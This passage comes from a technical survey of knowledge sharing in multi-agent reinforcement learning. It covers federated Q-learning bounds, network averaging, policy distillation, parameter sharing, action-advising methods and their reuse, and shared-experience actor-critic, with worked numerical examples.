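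Salgia and Chi proved that any algorithm of this type needs at least about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of communication, up to logarithmic factors, to gain any speed-up from having more agents. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that count substantially toward the discounted return. Their algorithm meets this limit. The method of Woo and colleagues needs up to about $N/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, so for 100 agents and $\gamma = 0.9$ it needs up to roughly 1,000 rounds, compared with roughly 10 for Salgia and Chi's. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) extends the N-fold speed-up to tasks that maximize the average reward per step, again with a number of rounds that does not grow with the number of agents.

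Real agents have no simulator that samples every state at once, so each updates only its estimates for the state-action pairs it visits. Woo and colleagues showed that no single agent needs to visit every pair, as long as the group covers them all. Plain averaging is inefficient in this setting, because agents that have never visited a pair dilute the estimate of one that has. If only one of $N$ agents ever visits some pair, their bound for plain averaging grows by a factor of $N$, which cancels the speed-up. They restored the speed-up by giving more weight, for each pair, to the agents that had updated it more often. This is expertise weighting with a score for each agent at each pair instead of one score per agent, which suits agents that are expert in different parts of the state space.

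The N-fold speed-up also assumes honest agents. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, studied agents that send false values. In their simulation of a task with 10 states and 5 actions, rewards were at most 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.5, so no true Q-value could exceed 2. Each dishonest agent added 10,000 to its values, which shifts the average by 100 if 1% of the agents do it.

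Their remedy has two parts. The agents leave the Q-table fixed between rounds and use their samples to estimate the transition probabilities, so that honest agents send similar values and false ones stand out. The server then splits the agents into groups, averages within each group and takes the median of the group averages. As long as fewer than half of the groups contain a bad agent, the median can't run off to an absurd value. If each agent draws $n$ samples for every state-action pair, the error falls as

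$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of bad agents. (The formula omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\gamma$.) The first term is the N-fold speed-up. Adding agents does nothing for the second, but more samples per agent shrink it to zero. The number of rounds is about $\log(Nn)/(1-\gamma)$, close to the minimum.

If the agents' environments differ, averaging too rarely can eliminate the speed-up. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) shows an N-fold speed-up when the agents average after every step, or when they take few enough local steps between averages given how much their environments differ. Beyond that point, extra local steps only use more samples. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves a more encouraging result for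 SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Agents in different environments get an N-fold speed-up, apart from smaller terms, while making several local updates between averages.

In all of these results, the speed-up comes from additional data. Huang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied a different case, in which additional learners train on the same data. In *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams*, they simulated teams of drones that look for chemical leaks or assess wildfires, where flying is dangerous and experience is therefore scarce. In each cluster, a few drones flew and stored their transitions in a common pool. Others trained on the pool, and the system then averaged their networks, first within each cluster and then across clusters.

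Adding learners used more energy but did not necessarily improve performance. The learners kept drawing the same high-priority transitions. If four learners each draw 64 transitions but cover only 128 different ones between them, half of the 256 draws are repeats. Performance depended more on how many transitions each learner used per update and on whether the few informative ones dominated those updates.

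### Averaging neural networks

Most of this theory concerns tables. For neural networks, the corresponding update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

but here the entries have no fixed meaning. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In network A the first unit receives $x$ and the second receives $-x$, and the output is their sum, which is $|x|$. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes $|x|$ too. In the average of A and B, both units receive $0 \cdot x$, and the output is zero everywhere. Two perfect networks have produced a useless one.

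The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and networks trained from different random starting weights end up with different orders. A layer of 32 units has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ equivalent orderings. Separately trained networks can also learn different features for the same task, and then no reordering makes them match.

A common starting point largely avoids this. If A and B begin as copies, the first unit of A still corresponds to the first unit of B after a little training, and the average lies close to both. Frequent averaging keeps it that way by returning the agents to a common point before they drift apart. In the extreme case, the agents average after every update. If each takes one step from the same weights $\theta$ along its own gradient $g_j$, the average is

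$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (\theta - \alpha g_j) = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j g_j$$

which is exactly the step that a single network would take on all the agents' data. As the interval grows the agents save communication, but the equivalence weakens.

*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes agents that work without a central server, averaging parameters only with their neighbours in a communication network, such as traffic lights at adjacent crossings. Many of these agents have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value, and they may exchange either or both. Ding and Pournaras also point out that merging policies alters the data the neighbours will collect, because a crossing that changes its signals changes the traffic at the next one. In ordinary federated learning,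 each participant trains on a fixed data set. The N-fold guarantees above do not cover this interaction between neighbours because they assume separate copies of the task.

Maisonhaute and colleagues tested averaging network weights in a shared environment, on a joint hunt like the one for which Tan tried sharing observations but not policies. Two hunters with limited sight both had to be near the prey to catch it. Each trained its own small network with PPO, which improves the policy directly but limits how much each update can change it. In one version the hunters broadcast what they saw, and in another they broadcast their network weights and averaged them. Over ten runs, hunters in both versions earned more reward than hunters that did not communicate.

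When the hunters shared observations, one that saw the prey could draw the other toward it. When they shared weights, one hunter's improvement spread to its partner, and results also varied less from run to run. Maisonhaute and colleagues do not rank the two kinds of message.

### Training one network to imitate another

Policy distillation avoids the matching problem by comparing what the networks do instead of their weights. The receiver takes a set of states $D$, looks up the probabilities that the sender's policy $\pi_j$ assigns to the actions in each, and adjusts its own parameters $\psi_i$ to reproduce them:

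$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i - \alpha \nabla_{\psi_i} \sum_{s \in D}\sum_a \pi_j(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_j(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)}$$

The double sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree on every state in $D$. If the sender picks the first of two actions 88% of the time and the receiver picks each half the time, that state contributes about 0.33. A sender that has only Q-values can convert them to probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.

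The two networks may differ in size, structure and starting weights, as long as they choose among the same actions and can both take the states as input. The sender can transmit its whole network or only its outputs for the states in $D$. A receiver can also learn from several senders at once by imitating each one on the states where that sender performs best, whereas averaging their weights might lose what each had learned.

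The drawbacks are the extra training and the choice of states. The receiver learns nothing reliable about situations unlike those in $D$.

### One network for every agent

Averaging the agents' networks after every step amounts to training one network. Parameter sharing trains a single network from the start, so there is nothing to merge and only one network to store and train, however many agents there are. If the agents have the same abilities and the same kind of task, whatever one learns is immediately available to the rest. They can still behave differently, because each acts on its own observations.

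Sharing one policy network fails when agents that see the same thing must act differently. Suppose two agents must each press one of two buttons, and both get a reward of 1 only if they press different ones. If they use the same network and see the same input, each presses the first button with the same probability $p$. They succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. Two separate policies can learn to press different buttons every time. A common fix is to give the network each agent's identity number as an extra input. This solves the button problem, but one set of weights must then represent every role, and updates for one role can interfere with another. Another fix is to use one network per group of similar agents.

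Sharing a policy can cause problems even when the agents are identical. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets $1 + D$, and the cooperator gets $-D$. All the agents used one deep Q-network and one replay buffer. Each agent saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours, so there were 32 possible states.

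Weng and Lee varied $D$ from 0.1 to 0.4, along with the amount of exploration during training, and measured how often the agents cooperated once learning had stopped. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation fell steadily as either one rose. The Q-values stayed bounded, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. They attribute this to the shared network receiving conflicting data from agents in different situations, so that it cannot distinguish between the two actions.

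The remedies they tried give mixed support to this. They split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. This reduced sharing made the agents less sensitive to heavy exploration, but they cooperated far less to begin with. Weng and Lee therefore defined collapse as cooperation below 0.15 for the groups, against 0.55 for the single network. They did not test 900 fully separate learners. Low cooperation is also not a clear sign of failure in this game, because a defector always earns more than a cooperator against the same moves by its neighbours.

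The other remedy kept one network for all 900 agents but gave it more information. The same five moves can mean one thing early in training, when the neighbours act almost at random, and another later. Adding only the current exploration level or only the stage of training to each agent's input helped in some conditions but not in others. When the input included both, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased.

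## Action advice from one agent to another

Advice doesn't require merging tables or networks, because each message is a single action and the receiver still updates with its own learning rule. Lin and Clouse experimented with teachers in the 1990s, but most later work builds on the framework in Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013). They gave the teacher a fixed number of messages and studied when it should send them.

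Their teacher has already learned the task and no longer changes its policy $\pi$, while the student starts from nothing. Each step of the student's training goes as follows:

1. The teacher observes the student's state $s$.
2. If the teacher has advice left and its rule for spending it applies, it names the action $\pi(s)$, and its budget falls by one.
3. The student takes the advised action or, without advice, chooses for itself.
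4. The student observes the reward and the next state and makes its ordinary update.

The student treats advice as a lucky exploratory move, so Q-learning needs almost no modification. The teacher cannot see or change anything inside the student, and the two need only have the same set of actions. Torrey and Taylor set an advice budget mainly because they hoped such teachers might one day train people, whose patience is limited. They also noted that some tasks restrict communication and that too much advice could hinder a student very different from its teacher.

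Whether a student repeats an advised action on its own depends on its initial Q-values. Suppose a student with a learning rate of 0.1 follows advice and earns a reward of 5 as the episode ends. If all its Q-values started at 10, the value of the advised action falls to 9.5, and the student will try every other action before it returns to this one. If they started at 0, the value rises to 0.5, and the student repeats the action on its next visit. Torrey and Taylor therefore used low initial values, and students that start with high ones would probably gain less from advice.

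### Spending a limited budget

The simplest rule is early advising: the teacher advises in the first $n$ states that the student meets and then stops. This should work well if all states matter equally. But in many games most moves are harmless and a few decide the outcome. Torrey and Taylor measured the importance of a state by the spread of the teacher's Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

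In importance advising, the teacher advises only where $I(s)$ reaches a threshold $t$. Suppose a Pac-Man teacher values the two directions at a junction at 900 and 850 points. The importance is 50, so with a threshold of 200 the teacher withholds its advice. If a ghost lowers the second value to 300, the importance is 600 and the teacher advises. Because the formula uses the worst action, a state can count as important even if the student would never choose that action.

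Mistake correcting deals with this by having the student announce its intended action, so that the teacher replies only if it would have chosen differently. The announcements require an extra message at every step, and Torrey and Taylor regarded the method as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve. Their fourth method, predictive advising, needs no announcements. After every episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the student's recent moves and uses it to guess what the student will do.

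They tested all four methods on Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played game. Some agents described the maze with 16 simple features and could learn to score about 2,600 points per game. Others used 7 carefully designed features and could reach about 3,800, compared with 250 for an agent that moves at random.

Even early advising sped up learning considerably for students with 16 features, but it made no significant difference for students with 7, who had a more complicated policy to learn. In both groups, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising was also better than importance advising, and it matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature students although its guesses were right only 79% of the time. The teachers and students in these comparisons had the same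 features, but some of the gains persisted when their features differed.

The best timing for advice also varied. Teachers of 16-feature students did best when they gave most of their advice within ten games. When the teacher and student both used 7 features, mistake correcting worked best when the teacher spread its advice over 100 games.

The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a budget of 100, importance advising and mistake correcting tended to have a small advantage, but the classifier was right only about half the time and predictive advising no longer led. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which slightly favours the methods with a threshold over early advising, which has none.

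The choice of teacher matters as well as the timing of advice. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that a Pac-Man teacher's average score is not enough to judge its advice. They recommend also checking the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For example, two teachers that both average 2,000 points, with standard deviations of 200 and 1,000, have coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5.

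### Advice between agents that are all learning

Agents that learn together have no trained teacher. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) argued in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that such agents can still help each other, because one may have explored a region that another has not, or may have joined the group earlier. But it is hard to know whose advice to trust. The importance measure is misleading here because an untrained agent's Q-values depend heavily on what it tried first, so a wide gap between the values of two actions may come from a single lucky episode.

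Their agents decide state by state. An agent that is unsure what to do broadcasts its state to its teammates, and any teammate that is confident about that state replies with its own best action. If several reply, the agent follows the majority. Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it. The probabilities of asking and of answering are

$$P_{\text{ask}}(s) = (1+v_a)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}, \qquad P_{\text{give}}(s) = 1-(1+v_g)^{-c(s)}$$

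where $n(s)$ is the number of times that the agent in question has visited the state, $v_a$ and $v_g$ are scaling constants, and $c(s)$ is the adviser's confidence. An agent always asks in a state it has never visited. With $v_a = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, it asks with probability $1.5^{-2} = 0.44$ after 4 visits and $1.5^{-4} = 0.20$ after 16.

Da Silva and colleagues tried two measures of confidence. AdHocVisit uses only the number of visits, $c(s) = \log_2 n(s)$, so it works with any learning algorithm. With $v_g = 0.5$, a teammate that has visited the state 16 times answers with probability $1 - 1.5^{-4} = 0.80$. AdHocTD also takes into account how much the choice seems to matter:

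$$c(s) = \sqrt{n(s)}\,\left(\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\right)$$

With $v_g = 1.5$ and 16 visits, an adviser answers with probability 0.84 if the values of its best and worst actions differ by 0.5, and with probability 0.31 if they differ by only 0.1.

The test was a simulated game of robot soccer in which three learners attack a goal defended by a strong, fixed goalkeeper. The player with the ball can shoot, dribble, or pass to the nearer or farther teammate. All three get a reward of 1 for a goal and −1 for losing the ball. Both budgets were 1,000, and the results are averages over 50 runs of 5,000 episodes.

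From about episode 1,400 to the end of training, players using AdHocTD scored in significantly more of their test episodes than players without advice. They used less than 40% of their budget. AdHocVisit had a significant advantage only in parts of training, including the last 1,000 episodes. When each player instead had one fixed teammate as a teacher that followed the importance rule, the team did worse between about episodes 100 and 750 than it did without advice. It used its whole budget in that period and gained nothing afterwards.

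Letting the players announce their intended actions reduced how much advice AdHocTD and AdHocVisit used without changing their results, but it made the fixed pairs worse, because their budget lasted longer and they gave more misleading advice. Replacing one of the three learners with an already trained agent helped every team, including the one without advice.

AdHocTD produced a modest gain. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, ran the same game for 10,000 episodes with budgets of 600. Averaged over training, teams with AdHocTD scored in 61.9% of test episodes, compared with 59.9% for teams without advice.

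### Asking when uncertain

Visit counts don't help an agent that rarely sees the same state twice. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced them with random network distillation. Each agent has a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on the states the agent meets. The second network's error is small for familiar states and large for new ones, so the agent can use it instead of a count to decide when to ask for advice.

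An agent that measures familiarity this way may stop asking for advice before a teacher becomes available. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) avoids this by training the copying network only on states in which the student has received advice. A student whose teacher becomes available late will therefore still ask in states it has visited often.

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured uncertainty about the Q-values themselves. They gave the student's network several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start with different weights and can train on different samples, so they disagree most where the agent has little data. The uncertainty is the variance across heads, averaged over the actions:

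$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} \operatorname{var}\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_h(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose three heads value one action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. The variances are 0.06 and 0.167, so their average, $\mu$, is about 0.113. This is slightly above 0.11, the threshold for asking in the grid experiment, so the student would ask for advice.

The student monitors its own uncertainty and asks the teacher for advice when it is uncertain, so the teacher does not have to watch every step, as it does in importance advising. The teacher also needs no Q-values, so it can be a person or an older program. On a small grid with holes to avoid and on the Atari game Pong, this method did better than importance advising, advice at random moments and no advice. However, the student may be very uncertain in a state where all its options are equally good, and advice there is wasted.

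### Learning when and what to advise

All these rules are hand-made, and the adviser always recommends the action it would take itself. In LeCTR, the algorithm introduced in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018), agents learn both the task and how to advise by trial and error. Each of two agents has one policy for the task and two for advising. The student policy receives the agent's observation and Q-values and decides whether to ask for advice. The teacher policy receives the student's observation, along with both agents' Q-values for it, and either recommends an action or declines.

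LeCTR's training alternates between two phases. First, the agents learn the task from scratch while they use their current advising policies. Then LeCTR improves those policies, using rewards that reflect how much the advice helped the other agent learn.

The choice of this reward strongly affects how well students learn to act alone. In a simple repeated game, Omidshafiei and colleagues rewarded advisers with the points that the advised actions earned. The advisers learned to recommend the best action every time, so scores rose during training, but the students performed poorly when they acted alone. The reward that worked best was 1 if the student's estimate of its own future return exceeded a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

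In one test, the two agents moved along a corridor of 17 cells and earned a reward only if they reached opposite goals. Another test used a 17-by-5-cell room. The table gives the average final value over many runs, where higher is better.

| Method in the tests by Omidshafiei and colleagues | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising | 0.67 | 0.57 |
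| AdHocVisit | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| AdHocTD | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LeCTR | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Early advising failed completely even though the advisers in that test were already experts. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute such failures to over-advising. In this task, a likely reason is that an agent that has learned to go left tells its partner to do the same, so both end up at the same goal.

They also tested a communication cost in the corridor task by deducting 0.5 from the advising reward per piece of advice. Without the cost, the agents advised each other to go in opposite directions. With it, one agent took the lead and advised its partner to go the opposite way from itself, while the partner rarely gave advice. The deductions for advice in both directions cancelled out the reward that the advice brought.

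LeCTR needs far more training than the hand-made rules because the agents relearn the task from scratch in every round. Part of its training is also centralised, although the agents advise each other without a central controller afterwards. The extra training is easier to justify if the same advisers can help with several tasks. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that they can, at least when the tasks are closely related. Advising policies trained in one room raised the area under the learning curve, a measure of learning speed, from 24 to 68 in a mirrored version of the room.

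### Using advice more than once

The main weakness of advice is that each message applies to one state and is used once. The student may forget the recommendation after one update, which is a particular problem when results are noisy. Suppose a coach correctly advises a shot that scores 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a goal and −1 for a miss, so the shot is worth 0.2 on average. The student's Q-values all start at zero and its learning rate is 0.1. In 40% of cases the first shot misses, the shot's Q-value falls to −0.1, and the student prefers its other options from then on. If the student takes the advised shot five times before it judges for itself, the chance that the Q-value is negative falls to 32%.

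Zhu and colleagues compared three ways for a student to store advice and reuse it when it returns to the same state. In the first, it repeats the advised action as long as doing so raises the action's Q-value by more than a set amount. In the second, it repeats the action a fixed number of times. In the third, it repeats the action with probability $\rho^m$, where $m is the number of times it has already done so. At $\rho = 0.9$, this probability falls to 35% after ten repetitions. All three methods used AdHocTD to decide when to ask for advice and when to give it.

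These methods were tested on a version of Mario with a trained teacher, a grid where four learners had to surround a prey, and robot soccer. The figures are averages over training, using the best of three settings for each reuse rule.

| Use of advice in the tests by Zhu and colleagues | Mario: reward | Prey: steps to capture | Soccer: episodes with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,286 | 388 | 59.9% |
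| Once only | 1,239 | 371 | 61.9% |
| Again while the Q-value rises | 1,362 | 449 | 62.3% |
| A fixed number of times | 1,538 | 325 | 63.6% |
| With decaying probability | 1,520 | 313 | 64.0% |

In Mario, a student that used each piece of advice only once did better than an independent learner at first but fell behind later. Reusing advice reversed this loss, but too much reuse was harmful. At $\rho = 0.99$, the soccer players scored in only 56.2% of test episodes, fewer than without any advice, because they rarely explored for themselves.

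Stored advice can be looked up only if exactly the same state recurs. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lets advisers use a slightly different state. For example, if a robot describes its surroundings by whether each of the eight neighbouring cells contains an obstacle, a teammate can advise it from a state that differs in one cell. The adviser adds random noise to its Q-values for that state and sends them to the robot. The method was more efficient than earlier ones in complex environments.

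In video games, a student can generalise its teacher's advice by learning to imitate it. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the student asks for advice at every step until its budget runs out, then trains a separate network on the states and the actions recommended in them. To check whether a state is familiar, the student runs it through this network 100 times with dropout, which switches off different units at random each time. If the answers hardly vary, the student can use the imitated advice instead of a random exploratory move. It does this in only about half of the episodes to keep its data varied.

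Students that received 10,000 recommendations from the teacher, equal to 0.3% of the training steps, reused advice between 67,000 and 105,000 times on three Atari games. The imitated advice matched the teacher's in 54% of cases in Enduro, 68% in Pong and 85% in Freeway. In Pong, the final score rose from −2.8 without advice to 6.7 with early advising and 13.4 with reuse. In Freeway, where the imitation was most accurate, reuse raised the score only from 30.4 with early advising to 31.3. Each result is an average over only three runs.

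Their follow-up, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), also used the imitation network to decide when to ask, so the student saved its budget for unfamiliar states. The student set the threshold for familiarity automatically and kept reusing advice after it mostly stopped exploring, which increased reuse about tenfold. With a budget of 25,000 advised steps (0.5% of training), the final score in Seaquest rose from 4,496 without advice to 8,614, slightly above the teacher's 8,178. In Q\*bert, early advising alone was worse than no advice (2,278 against 3,155), while the full method reached 3,814. Extending the period of reuse helped more than any other change.

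*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves more of the decision to the student, which chooses at each step whether to follow its own policy, use its model of the teacher or ask the real teacher, depending on its own uncertainty and the model's.

Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, returned to persistent advising, which stores individual pieces of advice. An existing extension, broad-persistent advising, groups similar states into clusters and reuses advice within each cluster. But the clusters can be very coarse. An earlier robot task with camera images as states had only four.

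Liang and Cruz instead trained an encoder network to turn the last 16 states into a short list of numbers that can be used to predict the teacher's action. The student stores these numbers with each piece of advice. When it has no new advice, it finds up to five of the most similar situations in its memory and follows their majority or average action if they agree well enough. The chance of reusing advice starts at 80% and decays.

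The experiments compared the methods on two pole-balancing tasks and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that must learn to walk, with and without its velocity readings. On Ant, storing exact states led to no reuse because no state recurred. With the encoder, students reused advice about 120,000 times and learned faster early in training than with the other methods. With the clusters, they reused it more often, about 142,000 times, so the faster early learning with the encoder probably came from better matches.

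The advantage did not always last. In the pole-balancing task with continuous actions, students with the encoder did worse later in training, possibly because averaging old advice gave them unsuitable actions. On Ant, a looser criterion for similarity sped up early learning but ultimately prevented convergence. The comparison also favours the encoder because it trained on extra data from the teacher beforehand, which Liang and Cruz acknowledge may account for part of the improvement. Their teacher also gave advice at half of all steps, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the Atari experiments.

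### Bad advice

With a finite budget, bad advice eventually stops, and a tabular Q-learner that keeps exploring adequately will still converge to the correct values. Bad advice therefore mostly slows learning. The student also gathers less varied data and may not discover a better strategy than its adviser's.

Reusing advice multiplies the harm done by wrong advice. Liang and Cruz tested an adviser that was right only 90% of the time and found that their method was still sensitive to errors, because the encoder finds similar situations but does not check whether the stored advice was good.

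The majority vote used by da Silva and colleagues is one safeguard. With two possible actions and three advisers that are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, which is quite possible early in training, the majority is right 35% of the time. Another safeguard is to let a confident student refuse advice, as in a method by Zhan and colleagues that da Silva and colleagues describe.

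Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have students treat advice as evidence instead of an order. Each adviser sends both its best and its worst action for the student's observation, with the probability it gives to each. The student raises its own probability for a recommended action and lowers it for a discouraged one. For a recommended action, with a single adviser, the change is

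$$p \leftarrow p + w_p\,\tau\,(p_b - p) \quad \text{if } p_b > p$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the action, $p_b$ is the adviser's, $w_p$ is the current weight for positive advice, and $\tau$ sets the size of the step. If $p = 0.25$, $p_b = 0.85$ and both $w_p$ and $\tau$ are 0.5, the probability rises to 0.40 before rescaling, whereas a student that simply obeyed would take the action with certainty.

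Warnings about bad actions count most at first, when agents fail often and have little good advice to give, but recommendations gradually come to count more. An adviser replies only if it has seen the observation more often than the student has or assigns it a higher value. In tasks where the best strategy was harder to find than a mediocre one, this method learned faster and performed better in the end than the methods Ba and colleagues compared it with.

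These safeguards assume that advisers are honest. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which they used techniques from differential privacy to reduce the damage done by malicious agents, which give false advice to slow down the others. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record on a result.

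## How a learner uses another agent's experience

An adviser has to know a good action before its message is worth anything. A sender of transitions doesn't, because a transition only records what one action led to, and the receiver draws its own conclusion. The receiver can treat the record like one of its own if four conditions hold:

1. The environment responds to the receiver as it responded to the sender, with the same transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$.
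2. The recorded state and action mean the same thing to both agents.
3. The receiver would have earned the recorded reward for the same step.
4. The receiver's learning rule can use data that another policy produced.

### Rules, states and rewards

Agents in identical copies of one task meet the first three conditions automatically. If the copies differ, collecting more data does not remove the resulting error. Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time for the sender and 50% of the time for the receiver. If the receiver learns from equal amounts of its own data and the sender's, its estimate of the move's success rate will approach 70% instead of the correct 50%.

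Agents in a shared environment never quite meet the first condition, even if they are identical. Robots A and B face different partners because each robot's surroundings include the other.

Whether a state means the same thing to both agents depends on how they describe it. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) simulated warehouse robots that each see a 3-by-3 square centred on themselves. A shelf straight ahead looks the same to every robot, so any of them can learn from another's experience. If the state lists the agents by name, the receiver must first swap its own entry with the sender's. The derivation of the paper's method assumes that such a swap exists and leaves the rules and rewards unchanged.

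A learner with a recurrent network must also build its own memory of the shared experience. A recurrent network summarises what it has seen in a list of numbers, and those numbers would mean something different in another agent's network. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, therefore stored whole episodes, which the receiver runs through its own network from the start.

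The reward condition is harder to meet when agents interact. Christianos and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends on its own action, not on the others' actions. This is only approximately true in one of their test games, where agents collect food together. An agent that lifts an item with one equally skilled partner gets half the item's value, and with two such partners it gets a third. Independent learners already make the same approximation when they treat their partners as part of the environment. A later section covers the separate problem of agents with different reward functions.

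### Why Q-learning can use foreign transitions unchanged

Q-learning is off-policy, so its update does not depend on who chose the recorded action or how likely that choice was. The environment alone determines the reward and the next state. The sender's policy affects only which transitions the learner receives and how often. With a table of Q-values, this changes the speed of learning but not the final values, as long as the data keep covering every action in every state.

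This argument is not enough for neural networks. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents with a variant of DQN on 57 Atari games. The active agent played the game and filled a replay buffer. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on exactly the same batches in the same order, but played only when the researchers measured its score. The passive agent generally failed to learn the games properly, even though the data were good enough for the active agent.

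The favoured explanation is that a network must guess the values of actions that are rare in its data. An active agent that overrates an action soon tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. A passive agent learns only from the active agent's experience, so it can't test its own estimates this way. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

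Further tests supported this account. Training both networks towards the active agent's targets narrowed the gap only a little. In another test, a trained network was copied and then frozen, and the copy learned from the data the frozen network went on producing. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance declined rapidly. Extra training on the same data also made passive agents worse. Training the passive network to reproduce the active network's Q-values, which is a form of policy sharing, worked much better and closed the gap completely in some games.

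Including some of the passive agent's own experience also helped. The gap shrank substantially when that experience made up 10–20% of each batch, and it disappeared at 50%. Independent learners always have some data of their own, but it can be a small share of what they train on. If $N$ agents contribute equally to one buffer and sample from it at random, each agent's own share is $1/N$, or 50% for two agents and 10% for ten.

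### Why actor-critic methods need a correction

The critic of an actor-critic agent estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. $V(s)$ therefore depends on how often the agent takes each action, unlike a Q-learning target.

Suppose going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0, and either action ends the episode. If the sender goes left with probability 0.8 and the receiver with probability 0.1, the state's value is 0.8 under the sender's policy and 0.1 under the receiver's. A receiver that averaged the sender's rewards would wrongly estimate the value of its own policy as 0.8.

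Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each transition by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{receiver}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sender}}(a \mid s)}$$

The weight is $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ for left and $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ for right. The weighted average reward is $0.8 \times 0.125 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4.5 \times 0 = 0.1$, which is correct for the receiver.

Weighting adds noise, because a few transitions with large weights dominate the result. The average squared weight in this example is about 4.06, so by a common rule of thumb, 100 of the sender's transitions are worth about as much as 25 of the receiver's own. The weight is also undefined if the sender never takes an action that the receiver might take.

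### Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues built their algorithm, SEAC, on this correction. Each agent keeps its own policy and critic. At every training step, it updates both on its own transition and on those that all the other agents have just collected. Agent $i$ minimises the policy loss

$$L(\psi_i) = -\log \pi_i(a^i \mid o^i)\,\delta_i^i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a^k \mid o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k \mid o^k)}\, \log \pi_i(a^k \mid o^k)\,\delta_i^k$$

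with

$$\delta_i^k = r^k + \gamma V_i(o'^k) - V_i(o^k)$$

Here $o^k$, $a^k$, $r^k$ and $o'^k$ are agent $k$'s observation, action, reward and next observation. The term before the sum is the ordinary actor-critic loss on the agent's own data. If the TD error $\delta_i^i$ is positive, the action was better than agent $i$'s critic predicted, and reducing the loss makes that action more likely.

The sum applies the same rule to every other agent's transition. Each TD error $\delta_i^k$ uses the receiver's critic, so the receiver judges the outcome by its own expectations. The fraction is the importance weight, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the overall influence of foreign data. The critic's loss has the same structure, with the squared TD error in place of the product:

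$$L(\theta_i) = (\delta_i^i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a^k \mid o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k \mid o^k)}\,(\delta_i^k)^2$$

Christianos and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and found similar results over a wide range of values, though as $\lambda$ approaches zero the agents become ordinary separate learners.
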